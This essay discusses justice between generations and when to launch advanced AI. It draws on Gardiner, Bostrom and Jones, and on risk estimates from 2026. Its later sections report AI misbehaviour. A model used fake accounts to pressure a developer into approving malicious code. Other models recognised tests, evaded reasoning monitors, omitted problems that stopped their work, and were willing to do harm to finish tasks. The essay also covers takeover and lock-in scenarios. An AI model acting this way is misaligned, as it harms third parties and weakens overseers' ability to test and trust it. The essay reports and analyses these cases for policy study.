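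In what Gardiner calls the pure intergenerational problem, a generation engages in "intergenerational buck-passing", taking benefits now and leaving the burdens to its successors. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, thinks the problem is wrongly called an "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma", because everyone in a real prisoner's dilemma gains from cooperation, whereas here the first generation only loses by it.

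Buck-passing can also force later generations to do harm they would otherwise avoid. A generation that inherits deadly heat might have to burn more fuel to survive, and could plead self-defence for harming the people who come next. Similarly, if we left our children a world full of hostile AI systems, they might have to release powerful systems of their own before testing them properly.

The model is much starker than real life, where generations overlap and most parents care what happens to their children. Gardiner's *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* considers why people might still pass their problems on to later generations. They may be ruthless, or so shallow that they pursue things that aren't good even for themselves. Or they may care a great deal about their descendants but lack institutions through which to act on that concern, since companies answer to today's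 customers and governments to today's voters. Gardiner thinks this lack of institutions matters most, though he admits that how much people care is an empirical question. If he is right, we can trust living people more than the institutions that act for them.

### Moral corruption and the Paris Agreement

People who profit from an injustice have a motive to describe it as something else. Gardiner calls this moral corruption and says it can appear as unreasonable doubt, complacency, hypocrisy or, above all, selective attention. A politician can talk at length about uncertain forecasts and expensive energy while saying little about who will live with the damage. Gardiner suspects that scholars do this too. When they describe climate change as a dilemma between countries, they assume that every government protects its citizens for centuries to come, and so they overlook the conflict between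 generations.

Leaders may also adopt what Gardiner calls a shadow solution, a policy that deals with a problem only as far as it troubles the people in charge. *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner, 2026) argues that the Paris Agreement of 2015 is one. Under the agreement, governments set their own targets for cutting emissions and face no real penalty for missing them. Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, still said that "we can look into the eyes of our children and grandchildren". The EU's environment commissioner had said almost the same in 2001 about the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier agreement that failed.

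Because of their age, some leaders have a personal reason to accept weak climate policies. Gardiner cites a study of extreme weather which found that people over 55 in 2020 could expect little change in their lifetime exposure under current pledges, while children under ten could expect about four times as many extreme events even if warming stayed at 1.5°C.

The UN Environment Programme defends the Paris Agreement on the ground that forecasts of future emissions have fallen since 2015. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner replies that, by the programme's own figures, current policies still leave a 10% chance of more than 3.3°C of warming by 2100. He compares the agreement's defenders to a coach who has no chance of reaching the playoffs and claims credit for a couple of wins against weak teams.

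This is a good answer to people who call Paris a triumph, but it gives less support to Gardiner's theory. He expects governments to do a little more as the damage gets closer and their leaders grow older, so both inaction and modest action fit his prediction. He accepts that progress would count against his theory if it were so substantial, and of the right kind, that nobody could plausibly call it a shadow solution, but people who disagree about Paris will probably also disagree about whether any progress meets that test.

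Other philosophers accept much of Gardiner's account and want to add to it. *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets* (Fritsch 2026) stresses that companies competing for profits push costs onto other people, including future people, and threaten to move abroad if a government tries to stop them. Gardiner replies that state-owned companies and the Soviet bloc damaged the environment too. In AI, competition between companies could explain a reckless launch even if nobody involved was indifferent to the future, but a government that took over the companies would still face pressure from foreign rivals and its own voters.

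Fritsch also discusses Darrel Moellendorf's objection that if renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels, cutting emissions no longer requires a sacrifice from the living, so they have no cost to pass on. Fritsch answers that investors care more about profits than prices, and that fossil fuels are still more profitable. With AI, the equivalent of cheap solar power would be a safety method that also made models more useful. Companies would adopt such a method without considering the unborn, but we can't expect every precaution to be profitable.

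### How far AI resembles climate change

Gardiner lists AI, nuclear waste and ocean acidification among the problems that plausibly have the form of a perfect moral storm. He adds that in real cases, some of the storms are often weak or missing. AI looks like one of these cases.

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the harm | Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet | One system could kill or rule people everywhere | Yes |
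| Competition | Each country gains if only the others cut emissions | Each company or country may gain if only the others slow down | Yes |
| Who causes it | Billions of people and nearly every business | A few companies, with the governments that could restrain them | No |
| Institutions | Nobody can enforce limits worldwide | Nobody can enforce limits worldwide | Yes |
| Delay before the harm | Decades to thousands of years | Perhaps only years for extinction, perhaps generations for lock-in | Partly |
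| Chance to correct it | Later generations can stop adding to the damage | After extinction or lock-in, nobody can | No |
| Knowledge of the danger | We know what it is, but not exactly when it will strike | We do not know what form it will take | Partly |
| Moral theory | Puzzles about risk and about who will exist | The same puzzles | Yes |

An editorial in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022) illustrates the difference in knowledge with two ships. Climate change is like sailing towards a cliff in fog, when the crew know what a crash would be like but not where the cliff is. AI is like sailing into the Bermuda Triangle, where other ships have vanished and nobody really knows why. (The real Bermuda Triangle is no more dangerous than other busy waters, so people who doubt the risk from AI may rather like the comparison.)

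Agreement should be easier to reach because so few companies build the most advanced systems. Industry leaders quickly backed the idea of pacing, while governments have been negotiating about the climate for more than thirty years. But endorsing an idea is easy, and concentration is also risky. Gardiner distinguishes leaders who neglect future citizens from leaders who look after only a small elite, including themselves. The second kind of neglect becomes easier when a handful of people can decide for everyone.

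The companies may be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, which Gardiner also discusses, each hunter can catch a hare alone, but all must cooperate to catch a stag. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only if he doubts the others will turn up. If AI companies would all rather wait as long as the others do, they need a way to check on each other more than they need penalties. If each would rather race ahead while the others wait, they need both.

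Gardiner warns that a climate agreement may give the people now in charge everything they want and still do little for those who come later. Similarly, AI companies could keep a promise to wait until the risk was low enough for their own purposes, and still leave later generations with more danger than those generations would have accepted.

AI differs from climate change most in how soon the harm could come. A company head whose system killed everyone would die too, along with any children, while oil executives in 1970 faced no comparable danger. Even completely selfish people therefore have a strong reason to be careful with AI, and a launch that might kill everyone within five years is not purely a case of passing the buck to later generations.

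Self-interest makes people careful only up to a point. In Bostrom's model, people who count only their own expected years launch advanced AI at a much higher risk than people who would give up some of those years for their successors. The living would bear the extra risk but also impose it on everyone who might have come after them. Old people have even more reason to hurry, and Gardiner points out that older, affluent people usually dominate decisions.

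Lock-in fits Gardiner's model much better. Suppose people hand more and more decisions to AI systems for forty years, grow richer throughout, and then discover that they cannot take the decisions back. A man who is sixty at the start and dies twenty-five years later enjoys the benefits and leaves his grandchildren to face the result. The main difference from climate change is that a later generation could still stop burning coal, whereas people born after a lock-in could not reverse it, which makes lock-in worse.

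The similar title of Kaas (2024), *The perfect technological storm*, has led to some confusion, but the paper is about complacency, not generations. Kaas argues that three problems together tempt people to give up responsibility for decisions they make with AI: they can't see how the systems work, they trust machines too readily, and they can't tell who should answer for the results. This complacency could arise within a single year and harm only people now alive, but it would also make them worse guardians of the future. If officials relied on one AI system's assessment that the next was safe, everyone involved might feel that somebody else had made the decision.

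### Self-serving arguments for speed and for delay

David Sacks argues that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Gardiner distrusts arguments of this form. Sacks treats the decision as a contest between countries and leaves out what the winner might do to people born later. Many people who want to develop AI quickly would also profit from doing so. Before Anthropic slowed its own work, its staff could expect to gain from every month it saved in development, because they owned shares in the company.

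The argument that a reckless rival would launch first can be true even if it is convenient for those who want to hurry. If it is true, waiting might leave later generations worse off too. How people act on the argument is one sign of whether they are biased. Someone who takes the danger from a rival seriously should be looking hard for an agreement that both sides can check. Gardiner describes governments that deplore a problem, blame everyone else for it and quietly enjoy the benefits of leaving things as they are. An AI company behaves the same way if it cites its competitors as a reason to hurry and then lobbies against rules that would bind them too.

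Bostrom's case for speed is a poor example of moral corruption because he says openly that he is counting only people who already exist, and anyone who disagrees with this assumption can change it and redo the calculation. A company that quoted his 97% figure without mentioning that he left out people not yet born would be a much better example.

Arguments for delay can be self-serving too. A healthy, well-paid lawyer of thirty may keep her job for longer if AI comes slowly, and she is young enough to wait for the cures, while Ada, at 85, is not. A leading company may welcome safety rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and safety researchers can expect more funding during a pause. These interests don't show that the people arguing for delay are wrong, just as owning shares in Anthropic doesn't show that its staff are wrong about the benefits of AI.

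Even delay can be a way of leaving a problem to later generations. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner’s “We Never Had Paris”*, describes the "handoff", in which an older person gives a frightening lecture about the climate and ends by telling the young that their generation can solve it. A government that stopped AI development for ten years and paid for no safety research would do much the same. It would protect its own voters from a bad launch, but the next government would face the same problem when chips were faster.

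One test for bias is whether people apply the same standard of evidence to AI's benefits as to its risks. Someone who considers the risks too speculative to justify regulation should also consider the cures too speculative to justify haste, and a campaigner who calls the cures a fantasy should be just as strict about predictions of disaster. Very few people in the debate would pass this test every time.

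Even so, there is more reason to worry about haste than about a pause. People harmed by a pause can vote, protest and go to court. When critics worried that institutions for the future would neglect the present, Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, replied that the living, unlike future people, can overturn any of today's policies that go too far. That power protects the living as a group better than it protects Ada, who may die before the next election, but even she has more protection than anyone born in 2150 will have had.

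Hourdequin worries that Gardiner's pessimism could be self-fulfilling. Some of her students accept that each generation will cheat the next, and conclude that only appeals to self-interest can work. That conclusion is less hopeless for AI than for the climate, because the living have so much to fear from a bad launch. But self-interest would protect later people only from dangers that the living expect to face themselves, so it would help least against a slow lock-in.

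### Who could speak for the unborn

Gardiner first proposed his own remedy in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014). He wants delegates from around the world to meet, as the framers of the American constitution did in 1787, and design permanent institutions that protect later generations. His guidelines include separate representatives for people born at different times and a time horizon of centuries at least. He expects that countries would have to give up some power, though he is not asking for a world government.

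Nobody has called the proposed convention, so it has no power over AI. Some critics think it would take too long. Gardiner replies that the Philadelphia convention lasted only a few months and that his critics' own methods haven't been quick either. But the delegates in Philadelphia came from twelve neighbouring states, and a worldwide convention would need the cooperation of governments that can't yet agree on much smaller things. The convention might be useful against later dangers, as Gardiner says, but AI companies release new models every few months, and it's unlikely to meet in time for the next few launches.

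The Philadelphia convention is also a warning that delegates can speak warmly of future generations and still betray people who are absent. The constitution it drafted promises to secure liberty for "ourselves and our Posterity", yet it protected the slave trade, and no enslaved person was a delegate.

A representative of the unborn cannot ask them what they want, and Anja Karnein objects that present people's interpretations of future interests could gain too much influence. Gardiner answers that every political institution risks bias, that checks and openness can limit it, and that people who raise this objection only against institutions for the future may be serving themselves. This doesn't quite meet the objection. Unlike voters whose politician misreads them, people born in 2300 cannot remove a delegate who claimed to speak for them in 2030.

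A representative of future people could avoid most of the guessing about what they will value by defending only what they will need in any case, such as health, education and the power to replace a bad government. In Kumar's terms, the representative would speak for the standpoint of whoever is alive in 2150, whether that is Leila or Leo.

A representative of future people also could not say how long the living should wait. People born in 2100 will probably have the cures whether advanced AI is launched in 2030 or 2040, so someone acting only for them would vote for nearly any delay that lowered the risk, and then vote to extend it. This is a good reason to let representatives of the future delay a launch for a limited time, but not to give them a permanent veto, because people alive now who could die waiting for the cures need representation too.

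Karnein would limit new institutions to threats that would force later people to spend most of their creative energies permanently on avoiding disaster. Gardiner responds by imagining a generation that inherits a thriving society and, out of laziness, runs it down to just short of Karnein's threshold. He is right that this would be outrageous. But the worst AI risks, extinction and permanent dictatorship, are far beyond that threshold, so even Karnein's narrower institutions would cover them. Gardiner's example is a better warning about slower losses, as when people let their skills and self-government decay because leaving everything to machines is easier.

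The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner to defend the interests of future people. The commissioner advises public bodies and can review their decisions. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another course. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed, though the cost also counted against it. The commissioner could question how a Welsh hospital uses AI, but has no authority over AI companies and couldn't delay a launch in California.

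The Act deals with the guessing problem by listing seven goals, including a healthier and a more equal Wales, and the commissioner judges decisions against them. Living politicians chose those goals, so the commissioner applies their idea of a good future. Later members of the Welsh parliament can change the list if they disagree, an option people would not have after a lock-in.

The UN Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, is much broader but has less force. Governments promised to take later people's needs and interests into account, but the declaration is not binding and gives nobody the power to stop an AI launch. It relies on those same governments to judge what the unborn would want. It also took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations. Gardiner had already called such a post "woefully inadequate", though perhaps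 useful for the time being. An envoy could at least embarrass a government in public, which matters more when a few governments and companies make most of the decisions.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the only one of these remedies that deals specifically with AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The compact is still a proposal and binds no one. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises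 international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), so developers in Britain may wait some time for either.

The compact gives future people no representative. But its main principle, that humans should control AI, requires little guesswork about them, since they will need that control to choose anything else for themselves. "Humans", however, could mean a single dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, and the people born under that dictator would control nothing. To protect them, the compact would have to require that the public be able to remove whoever is in charge.

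The powers of the independent checkers also matter. In July 2023 the heads of seven American AI companies accepted an obligation to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it, as Intergenerational Justice Review notes, but they could largely decide for themselves what counted as safe. Inspectors under the Manchester Compact would give later generations some real protection if they could delay a launch until the company fixed the problems they found. If they could only publish a report while the launch went ahead, Gardiner would have good reason to call the compact another shadow solution.

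## What waiting would cost and what it would buy

An inspector who could delay the launch of an AI system would still have to decide how long a delay was justified. People with the same views about justice can reach different answers because they disagree about how dangerous the system is, whether another year of research would make it safer, and how soon it would bring cures to the patients waiting for them.

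### How high the risk is

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models' misalignment would cause a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

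The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything.

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities may not apply to the next model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI automating AI research. Anthropic's argument leaves little room for error. The company thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but if one does, it considers the resulting catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

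Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is much more worried because he is thinking about models that do not exist yet. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the takeover risk over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not the board.

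If a takeover would require superintelligence, Christiano's one-year figures imply a chance of roughly 30% or more that people would lose control of it once it existed. That is closer than the 10% figure to the probability that Bostrom's models require, but it still isn't the chance that everyone dies. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and people have no more hope of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Survivors would live in a locked-in future, which Bostrom's models leave out.

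Surveys of researchers give lower figures, but the figures depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more likely, and at least one of these figures reflects the wording.

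More than half the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This is a policy preference that someone who puts the risk at 3% could share. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at above 10%. That is a clear prediction, but it is one person's judgement.

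Nobody has measured the risk of launching superintelligence, and how long to wait depends on the estimate used. In Bostrom's first timing model, if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once when the risk starts at 5%, but to wait about four and a half years when it starts at 30%.

### Whether time buys safety

The value of waiting depends on how much safer the system becomes in the meantime. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study a system capable of becoming superintelligent. The models of 2026 aren't superintelligent, so we can't use them to test whether he is right. But if studying a new system usually makes it much safer within months, we might expect to see some of that improvement in today's models already.

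OpenAI's results are mixed. The company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest with users than its predecessor. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention a problem, such as a missing file, that had kept it from doing the work properly. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. Progress over these two months was still much slower than in Bostrom's initial burst, in which researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year.

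The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with live internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

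Newer models behaved better, but Kobayashi reports in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. If better training is the reason, a few months of work made AI safer. But the models may just have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the results show only that the tests have become less useful.

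OpenAI has the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. But if half of the dangerous systems that would have been caught recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 40%. A system that passes then has a 0.6 / 1.6 chance, or about 38%, of being dangerous. An inspector who didn't know that systems were doing this would accept more than twice the risk she intended.

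Developers also may not be able to fix a fault once they find it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the summer's incidents partly to models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both in reports on earlier models.

It is also becoming harder to tell when a model is dangerous enough to require a pause. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, evaluators had added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if AI can complete three-day tasks today, in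 about a year it could complete month-long ones. Pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would therefore require tests that improve very quickly.

AI might do the safety research itself, as both Bostrom and Christiano hope. So far it seems to be better at the parts of research where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter because much of safety research consists of deciding what to measure and whether a reassuring result means anything.

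AI is speeding up the research that makes models more capable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

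Delaying a launch while training continues may achieve very little if safety research doesn't speed up as much as AI development. A company that waits a year could end up with better safety methods but a much more dangerous system. Pausing training would avoid this, but researchers would have only the existing system to study.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, before they reach the point at which Bostrom would pause, because he is worried about security. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company built superintelligence and then stopped to make it safe, an adversary could steal it and continue developing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano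 thinks fixing the security problem would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share his view.

This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to hurry towards superintelligence and then pause, because a company can't pause safely if it can't protect its system from theft. People can also check whether the security work has succeeded, whereas no one knows how many years of alignment research would be enough. Christiano himself doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

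The record of 2026 covers only a few months, when companies were also racing to make their models more capable, so it doesn't show that waiting is useless. A real pause, with more people and money on safety, might do much better. But the burst of safety progress Bostrom describes is still only a hope, and it would be unwise to approve a launch date that relied on it.

### How soon the living would benefit

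Delaying advanced AI seriously harms people alive now only if launching it early would save them. But a discovery can take years to reach patients. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a potential treatment for scarring of the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final trial that regulators usually require before approving a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

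Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly. Such a system might design a better drug in an afternoon, but the drug would still need long trials in people and then more time to reach patients around the world. His main models nevertheless assume that death rates fall as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully.

Suppose the cures arrive four years after launch. Ada, who is 85, has about a 53% chance of living to receive them, even if developers launch today and nothing goes wrong. If a cure would add 20 years to her life, a ten-year wait reduces her life expectancy by about five years, compared with about 11 without the lag. An immediate launch still reduces the life expectancy of Ben, who is 10, by about 13 years. For Ada's complaint to outweigh Ben's, success must add a little over 60 years of life, compared with about 24 without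 the lag.

Trials may not always take this long. In 2020 regulators authorised Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Vast funding sped up the work, as did how quickly trial volunteers caught the disease. Dying patients can sometimes get a drug before it is approved, and a superintelligence might predict side effects well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials. But trials of a treatment for ageing would be harder to speed up, because a harmful effect that takes ten years to appear won't show up in a one-year trial.

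A lag between launch and cures changes who benefits from an early launch more than how many benefit. If cures arrive four years after any launch, each year of delay still means another year's worth of people die before the cures come. With the lag, they are different people, most of whom are in better health today than Ada.

However, Bostrom's models overstate how many people would die during a short wait. They give everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.75% of the world's people die each year, because most are fairly young, though the death rate among those now alive will rise as they age. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in his model is when the risk falls to 19%. With realistic death rates for the next decade, that threshold drops to about 6 or 7%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight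 months to about ten years. This correction supports waiting even if only living people count and every year of life counts equally.

Some medical uses of AI could also continue while people wait for superintelligence. Insilico found rentosertib with far less capable systems, and a pause on only the most advanced models would not stop the drug's trial. The more existing AI can do for medicine, the less people like Ada lose by waiting.

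### Economists' estimates

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines a utilitarian planner who can use AI for as long as he likes and then switch it off. While it runs, incomes grow by 10% a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. When the planner stops, the danger ends and people keep the income they have gained. He should carry on as long as

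g / δ > v

The growth rate, g, is 10 times the yearly risk of extinction, δ. Jones starts the value of a year of life, v, at 6 times what a person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. The planner stops when v reaches 10, which is g / δ.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists represent by γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

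| γ | How long to use AI | Income at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

A planner who thinks γ is 1 would accept a one in three chance of human extinction to make the survivors enormously rich. If he thought γ was 2, he would stop before the end of the fifth year. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g / δ would be 5, which is below 6, so he would never switch AI on. Disagreement about γ can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the danger.

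When γ is above 1, the value of extra wealth is also limited. With Jones's starting values and a γ of 2, a one-off gamble that made everyone infinitely rich would justify at most a 14% risk of extinction. The value of extra years of life has no such limit, since a second forty years can be about as good as the first. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy, that would justify a risk of up to 50%, even if no one became richer. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner likewise tolerates far more risk when AI also cuts death rates. The strongest economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medical advances, which are the benefit most likely to come late.

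Jones's 2024 model is little help in deciding whether to wait, because it keeps the yearly risk the same however much people learn. It also assumes that people can safely switch AI off whenever they choose, which those who fear a lock-in doubt.

Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that richer people care more about safety. In Bostrom's summary, Jones argued in 2016 that this can be a reason to restrain growth or direct more research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run, because the world would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on protection. That argument works for AI only if the wealth comes before the danger, because if AI brings both in the same year, there may be no time to spend the money on protection.

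In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much money safety is worth. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid pandemic in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. American officials commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. If that risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5% of national income every year to remove it could be worthwhile.

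That is the most it could be worth, since nobody knows how much safety the money would buy. Jones therefore tries different assumptions about how effective the spending is and how large the risk is. In most cases, he finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion.

Spending on safety is easier to justify to Ada than a long wait, because it need not delay her cure and could even bring it closer. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and more funding lets research remove 20% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%. In Bostrom's model, the best wait then falls from 9.4 years to 7.3, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 10%. A government that asks people to wait while spending very little on safety research is therefore asking them to wait longer than necessary.

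### Which evidence would change which position

Better evidence would change what several theories recommend.

| Position | Finding that would favour launching sooner | Finding that would favour waiting longer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for the sake of the living | Waiting makes AI hardly any safer | Other medicine can slow ageing |
| Contractualism | Cures would come within months and add centuries of life | Cures would take many years or add little to a normal lifespan |
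| Maximin | An engineered pandemic could kill everyone, and only superintelligence could prevent it | No other danger comes close to extinction |
| Rawls's just savings | A fast launch would not endanger just institutions | A fast launch would make a dictatorship much more likely |
| Keeping options open | People could reliably switch off a bad system | People would soon depend on AI too heavily to switch it off |

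If another year of research would not lower the risk, launching at once is the best choice in Bostrom's models, as long as the gamble is worth taking at all. Someone applying maximin would recommend never launching, because the worst outcome would be just as bad next year.

Utilitarians who take an impersonal view would still favor waiting even if Ada's cure turned out to be very close, because on Bostrom's 2003 figures, even a small reduction in existential risk outweighs millions of years of delay. They would change their minds if waiting did not reduce the risk, or if it increased another danger.

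People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about whether possible people can be wronged, whether extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths it involves, and whether an old person who has had a full life has a weaker claim to more years than a child. Discoveries about AI could not answer the first two questions, and a medical trial could not answer the third.

Proof that the gamble improved everyone's life expectancy would not satisfy those who object to imposing the risk without consent. It might persuade more people to accept the gamble, but each of them would still have to be asked. Their agreement would be unnecessary only if the risk were as negligible as the ones we impose by crossing a street, and the estimates from 2026 all put the risk from superintelligence far higher.
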